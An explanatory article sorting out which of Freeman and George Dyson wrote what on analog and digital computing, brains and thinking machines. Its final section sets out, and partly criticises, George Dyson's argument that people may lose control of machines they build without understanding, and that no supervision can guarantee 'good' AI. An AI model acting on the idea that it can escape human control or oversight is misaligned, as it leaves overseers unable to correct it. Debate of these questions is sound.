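# Freeman Dyson and George Dyson on Machine Intelligence: Who Said What

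## The two Dysons and what each wrote about computers

Freeman Dyson (1923–2020) was an English-born mathematician and physicist who spent most of his career at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey. His son George Dyson (born 1953) is a historian of technology. Both men wrote about analog computing, brains and thinking machines, and both published most of their short pieces on these subjects on Edge, a website and discussion group founded by the literary agent John Brockman. A remark signed only "Dyson" can therefore come from either of them, and they disagreed on some points.

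Freeman trained as a mathematician. According to Press and Finkbeiner (2021) in *Freeman J. Dyson*, their memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, he took up an unproved conjecture in number theory at the end of the Second World War, having decided to stay in mathematics if he could prove it and leave if he could not. He gave up after three months and turned to physics. In 1949 he made his name by showing that three rival theories of how light and electrons interact, by Richard Feynman, Julian Schwinger and Shinichiro Tomonaga, were the same theory. He never took a doctorate. He became a professor at the Institute in late 1953 and held the post for more than sixty years, while also spending long periods on reactor design, defence advice to the US government and Project Orion, a plan for a spaceship propelled by exploding nuclear bombs. In the 1970s he also began to write for general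 readers, and nearly everything he said about computers is in this later, looser writing.

George was a few months old when his father took up the Princeton post. He grew up around the Institute, where the mathematician John von Neumann and his engineers had built one of the first stored-program computers, which began operating in 1951 with five kilobytes of memory. George never finished high school. He left for British Columbia at sixteen and spent about twenty years there, much of it designing kayaks. The biographical note on Edge credits him with books on the Aleut kayak, on the evolution of computing and telecommunications, and on Project Orion, his father's spaceship project. It also mentions an honorary doctorate from the University of Victoria. Kenneth Brower published a dual biography of the two men, *The Starship and the Canoe*, in 1978, long before George wrote anything about computers.

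### Analog, digital and neural network

Both men used the words "analog" and "digital" in most of what they wrote about computers. Freeman Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, illustrated them with a slide rule and an electronic calculator, respectively.

A slide rule is a pair of rulers that slide along each other. Each number's distance from the 1 is proportional to its logarithm, so adding two lengths multiplies two numbers. For example, log 2 + log 3 = log 6. On a scale ten centimetres long, the 2 is 3.01 cm from the 1, the 3 is 4.77 cm from it and the 6 is 7.78 cm from it. To multiply 2 by 3, the user lines up the 1 on the sliding ruler with the 2 on the fixed ruler, finds the 3 on the sliding ruler, and reads the 6 beside it. If the user slips by a tenth of a millimetre, the answer is off by about 0.01.

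An electronic calculator instead multiplies 2 by 3 in binary notation, where 2 is 10 and 3 is 11. A simple circuit shifts 11 one place to the left, which gives 110, the binary form of 6. The answer is exact, but if a fault flips the first digit, 110 becomes 010, which is 2.

Digital computing uses separate symbols, such as zeroes and ones, one step at a time, while analog computing uses continuously varying quantities, such as length or voltage. Freeman also illustrated the difference with music, using the LP record as the analog form and the CD as the digital one. Both Dysons later applied "analog" to much more than devices like the slide rule, but they extended the term in different ways.

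A neural network is harder to classify. It is a program built from many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and each connection has a strength, or weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the results and passes a number on. During training, the program compares the network's output with the output its makers want, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times. Today's chatbots are neural networks.

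The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram raised the difficulty with Freeman in a discussion that Edge later printed with *The Brain Is Full of Maps* (Freeman Dyson, 2019). Wolfram pointed out that neural networks depend on weights that are real numbers, which can vary continuously, and that this allows training to improve them in small steps. An ordinary computer nevertheless stores each weight as a string of digits. The program is therefore digital by the slide-rule standard, though it works by imitating something continuous.

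### The texts in order

Freeman Dyson came to the question through cosmology. In *Time without end* (1979), he asked whether an ever-expanding universe must freeze into permanent quiet, whether life and intelligence could survive in it indefinitely, and whether distant societies could keep in touch across it. His tentative answers were no, yes and maybe. He had first delivered this technical paper as four lectures at New York University in the autumn of 1978. It matters here because twenty years later the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman sent him a paper contradicting it, and the friendly argument that followed depended on how living things process information.

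Freeman lectured on the dispute while it was still going on. The text in NASA's *Life in the Universe*, from around 1999, reverses the two words in its title ("Is Life Digital or Analog?") and reports that neither side was yet willing to give way. By 13 March 2001, when he put his question to the Edge group, he had concluded that Krauss and Starkman were right if life is digital and that he was right if it is analog. George Dyson is the first name on Edge's list of people who replied, so a quotation from that page attributed only to "Dyson" could be from either man.

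Thirteen years later, Freeman asked the question about the brain rather than life in general. He gave a lecture titled "Are Brains Analog or Digital?" at University College Dublin on 19 May 2014, according to *Statutory Public Lecture of the School of Theoretical Physics* (2014), from the Dublin Institute for Advanced Studies (DIAS). DIAS is separate from the institute in Princeton where Freeman worked. In the abstract, he said he could not answer the question but thought brains are probably analog.

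George's first book on computing, *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), takes its title from an article that the novelist Samuel Butler published in 1863. Perseus Books describes the book as a history of the information revolution through the people who foresaw it, from Thomas Hobbes to von Neumann. Edge published selections in July 1997 as *Darwin Among the Machines; or, The Origins of Artificial Life*, where George said he had chosen the passages partly to credit his father with the hypothesis that life had two separate origins.

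George Dyson used the title *Turing's Cathedral* for both an essay and a book. The essay (2005) is about his visit to Google, whose engineers had invited him for the sixtieth anniversary of von Neumann's proposal for a digital computer. The book (2012) is a history of the machine that von Neumann built at the Institute, and Freeman was among the people George interviewed for it. Edge's *George Dyson*, an index of George's earlier pieces, lists the essay as "A Cathedral for Turing". At least one blog post, Psybertron Asks' *Turing's Castle*, credits the essay to Freeman.

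For 2015, Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think, and both Dysons answered. Freeman Dyson (2015), in the three sentences of *I Could Be Wrong*, wrote that he did not believe such machines existed or were likely to exist in the foreseeable future, and added that he was often wrong. George Dyson (2015), in the seven paragraphs of *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, was much readier to expect thinking machines, provided they were the right kind.

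The busiest year was 2019. George Dyson's *Childhood's End*, named after Arthur C. Clarke's 1953 novel about an alien takeover, opened a series of New Year's essays on Edge. Six weeks later, his essay *The Third Law* explained why the future of computing is analog. Edge then published talks that both men had given at the same meeting the previous September, Freeman's in June and George's *AI That Evolves in the Wild* in August. Each transcript includes a long discussion, and George also speaks in the one after Freeman's talk. George introduced himself at the meeting by saying "I'm not a scientist", which fairly reflects how differently the two men approached the same material.

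His latest book on the subject, *Analogia* (2020), is part history and part memoir. In the passages Brain Pickings (2021) quotes, George divides the history of people and their technology into four epochs and argues that the fourth returns us to the conditions of the first, among technologies we neither control nor fully understand.

In order of date, the texts are these:

| Year | Freeman Dyson | George Dyson |
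|---|---|---|
| 1979 | *Time without end*: technical paper in *Reviews of Modern Physics* | |
| 1997 | | *Darwin Among the Machines*: book, a history of ideas about machine intelligence |
| 2001 | *Is Life Analog or Digital?*: essay put as a question to the Edge group | |
| 2005 | | *Turing's Cathedral*: essay for Edge after a visit to Google |
| 2012 | | *Turing's Cathedral*: book, a history of von Neumann's computer |
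| 2014 | "Are Brains Analog or Digital?": public lecture in Dublin, with a DIAS abstract | |
| 2015 | *I Could Be Wrong*: three-sentence answer to Edge's yearly question | *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*: short essay answering the same question |
| January 2019 | | *Childhood's End*: New Year's essay for Edge |
| February 2019 | | *The Third Law*: essay, also a chapter in *Possible Minds* |
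| June 2019 | *The Brain Is Full of Maps*: transcript of a talk from September 2018 | |
| August 2019 | | *AI That Evolves in the Wild*: transcript of a talk from September 2018 |
| 2020 | | *Analogia*: book, part history and part memoir |

George Dyson wrote "The Third Law", one of twenty-five essays on artificial intelligence by well-known scientists and writers in *Possible Minds* (Brockman, 2019). Readers who remember only the surname may easily think of Freeman, the famous physicist, but he is not in the contents list, which places George between the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Long Now (2019), a San Francisco foundation that promotes long-term thinking, also named "historian George Dyson" when it pointed its readers to the essay.

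Freeman did take part in the project through the Possible Minds conference, which Brockman held in Morris, Connecticut, on 8 and 9 September 2018. The programme on Edge lists Freeman as a speaker on the first day and George on the second, and they are next to each other in the group photograph on Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference* page. Edge describes the meeting as a follow-up to the book, although it took place some months before the book went on sale. A line by Freeman "from Possible Minds" can therefore be genuine, as long as it comes from the conference.

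### Other Dysons, and a test by date

A first name does not always identify which Dyson is meant, because there are two George Dysons. Freeman's father was Sir George Dyson, a composer and music teacher. Press and Finkbeiner mention that he also wrote the British army's field manual on hand grenades. He has no part in this subject, but a library catalogue or search engine will mix him up with his grandson.

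Esther Dyson is a more likely source of confusion. She is Freeman's daughter and George's sister, a technology analyst and investor who also wrote for Edge. When *Darwin Among the Machines* came out in Britain, The Independent's *Books* column presented George as the youngest of a "dynasty of techno-gurus", with Freeman and Esther as the other two. In 2015 all three answered Edge's question about thinking machines and gave different opinions, so a reference to "Dyson, Edge, 2015" could mean any of them. In *Thinking Aloud About Thinking Machines*, Esther Dyson (2015) distinguished artificial intelligence, which she thought another computer could generally predict, from artificial life, which makes unpredictable mistakes and occasionally has a flash of genius. She then wondered why an immortal machine would be kind to anyone.

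The simplest way to check who made a comment is by its date. Freeman died on 28 February 2020, at the age of ninety-six. *Analogia* came out later that year, and chatbots came into wide use only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A comment by "Dyson" on either cannot be Freeman's, but it could be George's or Esther's.

The relevant date is when someone wrote or spoke the words, which can differ from the publication date. Edge put Freeman's last talk online nine months after he gave it, and reprints and reposts of his older essays can carry any date. Conversely, a 2022 text with "Dyson" as its author and "Freeman" in its title is by George, who wrote the Royal Society's memoir of his father, published that year. Both men were writing about computers from 1997 to early 2020, so a date in that period can't identify the author. The only way to tell is to check the full name at the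 top of the original page.

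## What each Dyson meant by analog computing

Freeman Dyson came to analog computing by asking whether life can last for ever, and George Dyson came to it through the history of computers and networks. Freeman classified a machine by whether the quantities that carry its information vary continuously. George classifies it by how the whole system uses its signals, whatever the hardware. A machine can therefore be analog by one test and not by the other.

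### Freeman's argument from a cooling universe

Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that any detailed forecast of the distant future has to allow for what intelligent beings might do to the universe. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material, so it could move into whatever body suited a colder universe. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman set out his reasoning before attacking it. If a creature's temperature halves, it thinks half as fast and uses a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy. A creature with a fixed store of energy can therefore keep thinking by getting colder.

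Waste heat limits how cold the creature can get. When its temperature halves, the most heat it can radiate falls to an eighth, but the heat it produces falls only to a quarter, so below some temperature it would overheat. Freeman proposed that the creature hibernate, waking for a shrinking fraction of the time but radiating heat all the time. Suppose its temperature and the fraction of time it is awake both fall with time t as t^(−p). The total time it experiences is then proportional to the integral of t^(−2p), which is infinite if p is at most 1/2. The total energy it uses is proportional to the integral of t^(−3p), which is finite if p is above 1/3. With p = 0.4, the creature would therefore experience unlimited time while using a finite amount of energy.

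Krauss and Starkman objected that an alarm clock to end each hibernation would itself use energy and would eventually break. They also argued that if the expansion of the universe is accelerating, as observations in the late 1990s suggested, a faint background radiation stays at a fixed temperature for ever, and life cannot cool below it.

Their most general objection came from quantum mechanics. A finite object can hold only certain amounts of energy, separated by gaps. When the typical thermal energy kT (Boltzmann's constant times temperature) is well below the gap E, the object almost stops radiating, because its emission scales roughly as e^(−E/kT). This factor is about 1 in 22,000 when kT is a tenth of E, and about 1 in 10^43 when kT is a hundredth of E. Erasing a memory gives off heat, which leaves the system in a lower energy state. Endless thinking would therefore need an infinite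 series of ever lower energy states, which no finite system has.

In March 1999, Freeman Dyson was already describing the dispute as one about computing. "They think digital and I think analogue," he told the journalist Michael Brooks (1999), in *Receding stars will leave us out in the cold*. In his full reply, a 2001 essay, he defined life as any material system that takes in and stores information, processes it, and uses it to run its own activities. A frozen system might keep its memories but could no longer process them, so by this definition it would be dead. He accepted that this would happen to any system that stores information in discrete states, in devices of fixed size.

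His exception was the Black Cloud, a living dust cloud from a science fiction novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. Its grains float in space and interact through electric and magnetic forces. Each grain freezes internally, but the grains keep moving relative to one another. Electric and gravitational energies vary inversely with distance, so the cloud must expand as it cools. Freeman said that the number of quantum states available to each grain then grows as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size.

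He left out the calculation. Quantum mechanics allows a particle roughly one state for each fixed-size cell of position and momentum. If the cloud becomes 100 times larger, a grain's energy of motion falls to a hundredth. Momentum is proportional to the square root of that energy, so it falls to a tenth. Each direction now has 100 × 1/10 = 10 times as many cells, and the three directions together have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as many. The states get closer together in energy as the cloud grows, so there is no fixed gap for the temperature to fall below.

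"Analog" in this argument means that the steps keep shrinking, which is a weaker condition than having no steps at all. Krauss describes the disagreement in the same way in Creative Nonfiction's *The Illusion of Immortality in a Physical Universe*, where he says it depends on whether the lumps of energy stay significant or become small enough to seem continuous. He and Starkman had already noted in their paper that a system could avoid the gap by growing along with the universe, though they thought this would bring its own difficulties. One is that memory grows very slowly. Having a thousand times as many states adds only about ten binary digits per grain, and the cloud has to become a hundred times larger to get them.

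Freeman overstated his case when he concluded that both sides were right, because the dust cloud answers the objection about energy gaps but not the one about accelerating expansion. In the later essay, Krauss still called the debate open, and a review, *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, also found it unclear whether life is ultimately digital or analog. John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik took a different approach in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, arguing that if the universe expands slightly unevenly, life could draw on tidal energy and process information forever.

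Nineteen people, including George, replied to Freeman's essay on Edge. In an April mailing-list post titled *"analog computer" = useless hypothesis?*, Spudboy100 (2001) locates the replies in issue 82 of Edge and quotes the physicist Lee Smolin's at length. George's definition of analog computing dates from 2019, so it can't be assumed to apply to what he told his father eighteen years earlier.

Smolin's reply raised a problem for both sides. Some results in quantum gravity imply that a region of finite area can yield only a finite amount of information, so continuous variables probably play no part in nature. He still thought life might survive by storing information in how things are knotted together, which cooling would not disturb. In *Freeman Dyson and Boris Tsirelson*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls putting the same limit, about 10^69 quantum bits per square metre, to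 Freeman in person. Freeman answered, "I'm not going to argue with you," and agreed that he had assumed an analog model. He may have conceded too much, because the limit rises with area. A cloud 100 times wider is allowed 10,000 times as much information, far more than its extra ten digits per grain.

### The Pour-El–Richards theorem

Freeman also cited a theorem about computable numbers that Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, mathematicians at the University of Minnesota, had proved about twenty years earlier. A number is computable if some program can calculate it to within any margin of error the user chooses. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (Boche and Pohl, 2022) gives the example of a capacitor losing its charge. Its voltage follows an exponential curve, and a digital computer working in fractions can never give that voltage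 exactly. The voltage is still computable, because a program can get as close to it as anyone likes.

Pour-El and Richards found a wave for which this fails. A program can compute the wave's starting shape everywhere, but no program can compute its height at a certain place and time.

The reason is that a program may be able to compute how high a curve is without being able to compute how steep it is. If a wave starts at rest and travels at speed 1, and its starting height f(r) depends only on the distance r from a centre, then its height at the centre at time 1 is f(1) + f′(1), the starting height plus the slope at distance 1. A program can print the code numbers of all programs that eventually stop, one after another, as a list a(1), a(2), a(3) and so on, but no program can decide whether a given number will ever appear in the list. The starting wave is a sum of ripples, where ripple number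 i has a height below 2^(−i) and a slope at distance 1 of 2^(−a(i)).

The heights shrink at a predictable rate, so anyone who needs the starting shape to about one part in a million can ignore every ripple after the twentieth. The slopes are not predictable in this way, because the number 1 might first appear on the list after a billion entries and raise the total by a half. *On Measurement and Computation* (2011) identifies this total, the sum of all the 2^(−a(i)), as the uncomputable number behind the proof. Boche and Pohl add that no program can reliably detect in advance which starting waves will cause this problem.

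Freeman concluded that analog computers are more powerful than digital ones, because a simple analog device could measure the field that no digital computer can calculate. This is the weak step in his argument, because a real instrument gives only a limited number of digits, and a computer could happen to print the same ones. The computer has no way to guarantee that its digits are right, but an instrument with errors of its own doesn't obviously provide that guarantee either.

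Freeman Dyson wrote that the imaginary wave "has nothing to do with biological information", and that the theorem does not prove analog life would survive better in the cold. The theorem only made that conclusion less surprising to him.

### Freeman on the brain

In the 2001 essay, Freeman called the information in our genes "certainly digital", since DNA spells it out in an alphabet of four letters. He left open whether the brain is digital or analog. He thought memories probably lie in the varying strengths of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, but nobody knew how those strengths changed. The brain's processing might turn out to be partly digital and partly analog, in which case copying a person into a computer might lose some of our "finer feelings and qualities". By 2014 he leaned towards analog. In the abstract of his Dublin lecture, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces,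 he wrote that we can transcribe our genomes but not our brains onto digital machines.

At the September 2018 meeting, Freeman Dyson suggested that the brain is "mainly an analog device", with small regions specialized for digital work. He argued that the brain turns signals from the eye into several maps of the scene and signals from the skin into maps of the body, and that much of its activity is transferring information from one map to another. A map, he said, is essentially an analog device because it uses one picture to represent another. He also noted that people pick out a face, or a snake in the grass, in a fraction of a second from an enormous store of remembered images. He thought it likely that the brain does this by comparing whole images without first turning them into digits.

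Freeman was guessing about a mechanism, and he admitted that he had no idea how the brain does it. Speed doesn't show whether his guess was right. The physicist Seth Lloyd reminded him that Google's neural networks had learned to recognize kittens, so digital machines could now get a sense of a whole image. Freeman agreed, but said that deep learning (training networks with many layers) imitates the comparison of images by translating them into digital language, and that the brain probably works differently.

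Freeman took a second example from a story by the computer designer W. Daniel Hillis, in which human speech evolved from the songs of apes. Freeman called song analog "from beginning to end" because singers pass on its sound and spirit, not the separate speech sounds. In the discussion of George's talk at the same meeting, Tom Griffiths described evidence against this from an experiment by Simon Kirby and his colleagues. People copied one another's tunes on slide whistles, which can glide smoothly between pitches. As the tunes passed from person to person, the copying quickly broke them into separate, repeated elements, turning a continuous signal into a digital one.

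### George's definition

In "The Third Law", George Dyson warns that there is "no precise distinction" between analog and digital computing. In general, he writes, digital computing deals with whole numbers, strings of bits, deterministic logic and time divided into steps, while analog computing deals with real numbers, nondeterministic logic and continuous functions.

George's example is finding the middle of a road. One way is to measure the width and halve it. If the road is 7.3 metres wide and the tape has marks only every 10 centimetres, the middle, at 3.65 metres, falls between two marks. The other way is to stretch a string across the road and fold it in half, which gives the middle without any numbers or marks. The string is an analog computer in the same sense as a slide rule, and Freeman would have accepted it as one.

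George then adds two conditions that go well beyond the string. The first is that in analog computing "complexity resides in network topology, not in code". What the system can do depends on which parts connect to which, and there is no list of instructions to read or edit. The second is pulse-frequency coding, in which information lies in how often signals arrive and not in their exact sequence. If a machine sends the number 200 in binary, it sends 11001000, and a fault that flips the first digit makes the receiver get 72. If it sends 200 pulses in a second and one goes missing, the receiver gets 199. George argues that analog computing tolerates errors, while digital computing has to correct them at every step.

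Each pulse either arrives or doesn't, but the rate of pulses is continuous. Anything that comes in large numbers, including bits, can have such a rate, which is how George extends the idea from nervous systems to the internet. When drivers' phones report their speed and position to a traffic map, digital processors handle every message, but the map depends on the overall flow and would hardly change if a few messages were lost. He writes that such systems treat streams of bits collectively, as a vacuum tube treats a flow of electrons.

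### Genes and brains

Both men claim that genes are digital and brains analog, but with different degrees of confidence. Freeman was sure about the genes from the start but took seventeen years to conclude that the brain is "mainly" analog. George states both halves as fact. He writes in "The Third Law" that the genetic system in every living cell is a stored-program computer and that "Brains aren't." He makes the same division in the introduction to his book *Analogia*, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Digital and Analog Coding*, where DNA stores instructions passed between generations and nervous systems provide intelligence and real-time control.

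They also give different reasons: Freeman argued from images and the speed of recognition, while George relies on von Neumann, who he says held that the brain computes with the relative frequency of pulses. An unhedged version that mentions pulses or control is more likely to come from George, and one that mentions maps or faces is more likely to come from Freeman.

### The exchanges of September 2018

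Their sharpest difference emerged at the Possible Minds conference, where both men spoke. Stephen Wolfram asked Freeman whether a neural network with real-number weights is analog or digital. "That's digital," Freeman said, and called it "a crude digital imitation of a natural process which was analog". Wolfram asked whether an analog version would need a continuous field instead of a table of weights. Freeman answered that images would "slide over each other somehow and match", with no need for twelve-digit accuracy.

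George Dyson told the same group that most of the interesting computing on the internet is already analog, meaning that it works with continuous functions and not with "discrete strings of code". By Freeman's standard this can't be right, because all the internet computing hardware George had in mind handles digits. The two agree more about neural networks. "The Third Law" describes most of them as simulations by digital computers, unlike the real ones in nature. This is close to Freeman's answer to Wolfram. George disagrees with his father about what happens when a great many digital machines work together.

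Hillis thought George was making too much of the difference between continuous and discrete. "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it," George replied. Hillis then distinguished two senses of "analog" that he said have nothing to do with each other. A system can be analog because its quantities vary continuously, or because its structure resembles the thing it represents, as a map resembles a landscape. A map made of pixels is digital, but it is still analog in the second sense.

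This seriously weakens Freeman's argument about maps. The brain's many maps show that it is analog in the second sense, but Freeman needed to show that it is analog in the first. It also weakens George's case, because having no separate program is a third property, as Hillis also pointed out, and a discrete network can have it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that what mattered was how a system is organized. George answered that nature produces great intelligence "without any digital programming" of the kind people take for granted. That answer defends his claim about code but gives up most of his claim about continuity.

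Hillis took Freeman to be making an engineering point, that designers had pushed digital methods too far, using a great deal of power, and that analog methods might do better. Hillis agreed with that. He took George to be claiming that analog and digital computation are fundamentally different, and he rejected that claim.

George had invited this reading by comparing the two kinds of computing to two sizes of infinity. The whole numbers are countable, meaning they can be listed one after another, but a line has too many points to list. The continuum hypothesis is the conjecture that no infinity lies between these two in size. George compared digital machines to the smaller infinity and living things to the larger. He said the digital world stays on the side of the smaller infinity however many transistors people add. He claimed that even the smallest analog system has "the full power of the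 continuum". When Hillis questioned the comparison, George explained that half a line contains as many points as the whole, and that the two kinds of computing "follow the same path". Hillis objected that half of a real signal has proportionally twice as much noise, and George did not reply to that.

Lloyd thought that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had settled the question in the 1940s. Shannon showed that a continuous signal with noise and limited power and bandwidth can carry at most B log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second, where B is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise can carry at most about 30,000 bits per second, however smoothly its voltage varies. George did not answer Lloyd. Lloyd's point refutes the idea that a physical device draws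 on the full power of the continuum, and it also counts against Freeman's suggestion that a simple instrument could read off an uncomputable number. It does not affect Freeman's account of the brain, because matching blurred images needs very little precision.

The physicist Neil Gershenfeld said that in an analog device, the size of the random fluctuations multiplied by the power consumed is a constant. Halving the fluctuations therefore doubles the power, and ten more binary digits of precision would take about 1,000 times as much power. A digital device needs only ten more digits. Analog computing therefore needs little power for rough work but a prohibitive amount for exact work, which supports Freeman's engineering point and weakens George's claim about "full power". George responded that analog machines, like nervous systems, have no algorithm, and that people are wrong to be "so obsessed"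 with finding one.

The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out a gap in Freeman's position. In Freeman's account, the brain works on a whole image at once. Chalmers said that if the brain obeys classical physics, its workings presumably break down into local mechanisms, each acting on part of the image, so an analog brain would be no more holistic than a digital one. Freeman called it "one of the big mysteries". When Chalmers asked whether local mechanisms of neurons would count, Freeman said he didn't know what a neuron is "and neither does anybody else".

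Just before this, Freeman had suggested that quantum coherence, which links the parts of a physical system, might connect the parts of an image, and that digitizing would destroy it. In 2001 he had set aside quantum explanations of the brain for lack of evidence. Gershenfeld replied that living things do use coherence, but only among a few interacting parts, because heat destroys it in larger groups. Freeman disagreed "totally", saying that coherence works beautifully over large distances. Lloyd gave the example of starlight, which can stay coherent for millions of years. As Gershenfeld pointed out, starlight crosses empty space without interacting with anything, but signals in a warm brain are not isolated in this way.

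## Whether machines will think, and who will control them

Freeman Dyson doubted that thinking machines would arrive in the foreseeable future and showed little interest in who would control them. George Dyson has expected machine intelligence since the 1990s but worries more about control. Both men argued from the difference between analog and digital computing. Progress in neural networks, which run on ordinary digital chips, has since weakened both arguments, Freeman's more than George's.

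### Freeman's doubts

In the interview that became The Irish Times' *We are on the wrong track with artificial intelligence*, given shortly before his Dublin lecture in May 2014, Freeman said that artificial intelligence had failed. He took this as a sign that researchers were wrong to imitate the brain, an analog device, with a digital one. He thought they should study the brain first: "if we could understand the brain perhaps we could imitate it successfully."

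The failure could have had other causes, such as computers that were too slow or too few examples for programs to learn from. Freeman left the question about brains open in his abstract for DIAS and expected that answering it would have practical consequences, but in the interview he was already drawing one.

Freeman did not want engineers to abandon digital computers, which he said "do a great job". But people had more data than they could understand, and he thought analog was the key to understanding it. His example was dynamic quantum clustering, a method his friend Marvin Weinstein invented. It treats each data point as a small blurred wave, uses the waves to work out a landscape of hills and valleys, and lets the points drift downhill under the equations of quantum mechanics. Similar points collect in the same valley. Freeman told The Irish Times that this brought "an analogue brain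 as a subroutine" into a digital program. The subroutine is useful, but it is itself digital. By the standard he applied to neural networks four years later, it is a digital imitation of a continuous process.

In his 2015 answer to Edge's question about thinking machines, Freeman Dyson said he did not believe in them. He ended by saying that if he was wrong, any thoughts he had about the question were irrelevant, and if he was right, the whole question was irrelevant.

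This dilemma works better as a joke than as an argument. Someone can be wrong about when a machine will arrive and still have useful ideas about what to do with it. Even if the machines are a long way off, people may need that time to prepare. The dilemma also assumes that only a thinking machine could cause serious trouble. George disagrees, and one of his main examples of a machine taking control is a traffic map.

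Freeman's 2003 essay for The New York Review of Books does not discuss AI risk, although its title suggests that it might. The Kurzweil Library's *The Future Needs Us!* (2003) describes the essay as a libertarian response to Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* and to Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In the novel, microscopic robots running software that learns from experience take over people's minds. Joy had argued in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species, and wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. Robotics appears in the essay only in Joy's words. Freeman wrote that the real danger lay in biological knowledge and not in gadgets "such as nanorobots or autonomous agents".

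Freeman had debated Joy at Davos in January 2001, where the organizers asked him to take an extreme libertarian position. He praised the biologists who halted gene-splicing experiments for ten months in the 1970s while they agreed on safety rules, and he opposed censoring research in advance. Freeman didn't extend this argument to AI, though a reader could do so by preferring voluntary rules to bans.

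### George's networks

In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), George argued that all intelligence is collective. He thought people and their machines were joining into a larger intelligence, much as nerve cells that aren't intelligent individually form a brain that is. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, points out that George ignored the usual picture of a single machine that passes for a person and used examples of groups that solve problems their members can't solve alone, such as free markets and many-celled organisms. Suber found the idea plausible but complained that George had confined it to brief, "sometimes oracular" remarks at the ends of chapters.

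In the excerpts on Edge, George Dyson relies heavily on Nils Barricelli, a mathematician who ran evolution experiments on von Neumann's computer in 1953. Barricelli filled a ring of 512 memory cells with random numbers, which he chose by drawing playing cards. Fixed rules decided where each number copied itself next, and a number could reproduce only if different numbers were present. Over thousands of generations, groups of numbers appeared that copied themselves, exchanged parts and repaired damage. Parasites also appeared, and Barricelli had to change the rules to stop them from taking over. In 1963, on a larger computer, his evolved programs briefly played a simple board game about as well as a human beginner.

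Barricelli remarked that nobody calls a person unintelligent because a single neuron needs no intelligence to do its job. George argued that, likewise, the failure of individual computers to act intelligently doesn't show that machines are unintelligent. He was right, but this only removes an objection, since a heap of sand also consists of unintelligent parts. George needed evidence that the whole network was solving problems, and beginner's play at a board game was weak support. He was already uneasy about control, writing that self-reproducing code was gaining "increasingly detailed and far-reaching control" over the conditions of human life.

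By 2005 George Dyson had found a better candidate in the search engine. When he visited Google, one of his hosts told him that the company was scanning books for an AI to read. In an essay he wrote after the visit, he explained why a search engine might succeed where ordinary programs had failed. Computers can solve many problems, and no program can solve certain others. But he thought people spend most of their lives dealing with a third kind of question, which a computer could answer if someone could state it precisely. For example, it is easier to draw something that looks like a cat than to say exactly what makes it look like one. A search engine avoids this difficulty by starting with a vast store of answers and matching them to the questions people ask.

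This part of the essay has held up well. Programmers never managed to write down what a cat looks like, and image recognition improved when they trained neural networks on examples instead. But George expected progress to come from code that worked more like molecules in a cell. An ordinary program fetches each item from an exact address in memory, while a molecule acts on the next suitable molecule that comes along. He predicted that pieces of code would start to meet and combine in this way, whereas engineers deliberately designed and trained the networks that learned to recognize cats.

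In his 2015 answer on Edge, George wrote that no individual deterministic machine would ever "think in the sense that we think". He argued that creative thought needs machines that can make mistakes, abandon logic and learn. But he said that at least one nondeterministic network of deterministic machines had already learned to think. He presumably meant the brain.

A network of deterministic machines can be unpredictable because its results can depend on how long messages take to arrive. Suppose a shared counter stands at 5, one computer sends an instruction to add 1, and another sends an instruction to double it. The result is 12 if the addition arrives first and 11 if the doubling arrives first, even though each computer follows fixed rules.

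Creativity probably doesn't depend on this kind of chance. A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, but the random choices can come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number into a fixed list of random-looking numbers. With the same starting number and the same order of arithmetic, the chatbot gives the same answer every time. It is then deterministic, yet it can still make mistakes and write sentences nobody has written before.

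### The three laws and the loophole

"The Third Law" is George Dyson's fullest argument about why people may lose control of machines. He begins with Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who warned in 1949 about control systems escaping human control. The first digital computers seemed to make the warning unnecessary, because programmers supervised them directly. George thinks this is no longer reassuring if something other than digital computing is taking over. He then gives three laws of artificial intelligence.

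The first law, which George credits to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, is that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. If a machine can go wrong in eight ways that each need a different correction, a controller with four corrections will fail in at least four cases. But George's wording is too strong. A thermostat is far simpler than a house and can still keep it at 20 degrees, because it only has to control the temperature. A controller needs only enough responses for the part of the system it controls, which may be small.

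The second law, which George attributes to von Neumann, is that a complex system is its own simplest description, so any attempt to reduce its behaviour to a formula makes matters more complicated. We can predict a planet's path for centuries with a few lines of equations, but the only way to find out everything a complex system in this sense will do is to run it.

The third law is older than George's name for it. It holds that a system simple enough to understand can't behave intelligently, and one complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand. Von Neumann's law partly supports the second half, since nobody can hold in mind a description as large as a brain. The first half is harder to defend. A simple chess program that searches through possible moves can beat most people, and its programmer can explain every step. George could reply that such a program isn't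 really intelligent, but if people stop calling a machine intelligent whenever they understand it, the law is true by definition and predicts nothing.

George says the third law comforts people who think machines can't surpass us until we understand intelligence. He thinks they have missed a loophole: "It is entirely possible to build something without understanding it." People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast did. George argues that engineers could likewise build a working brain without knowing how it works. He adds that no supervision by programmers or ethical advisers would close the loophole. He concludes that "provably 'good' AI is a myth" and that our relationship with true AI will always rest on faith.

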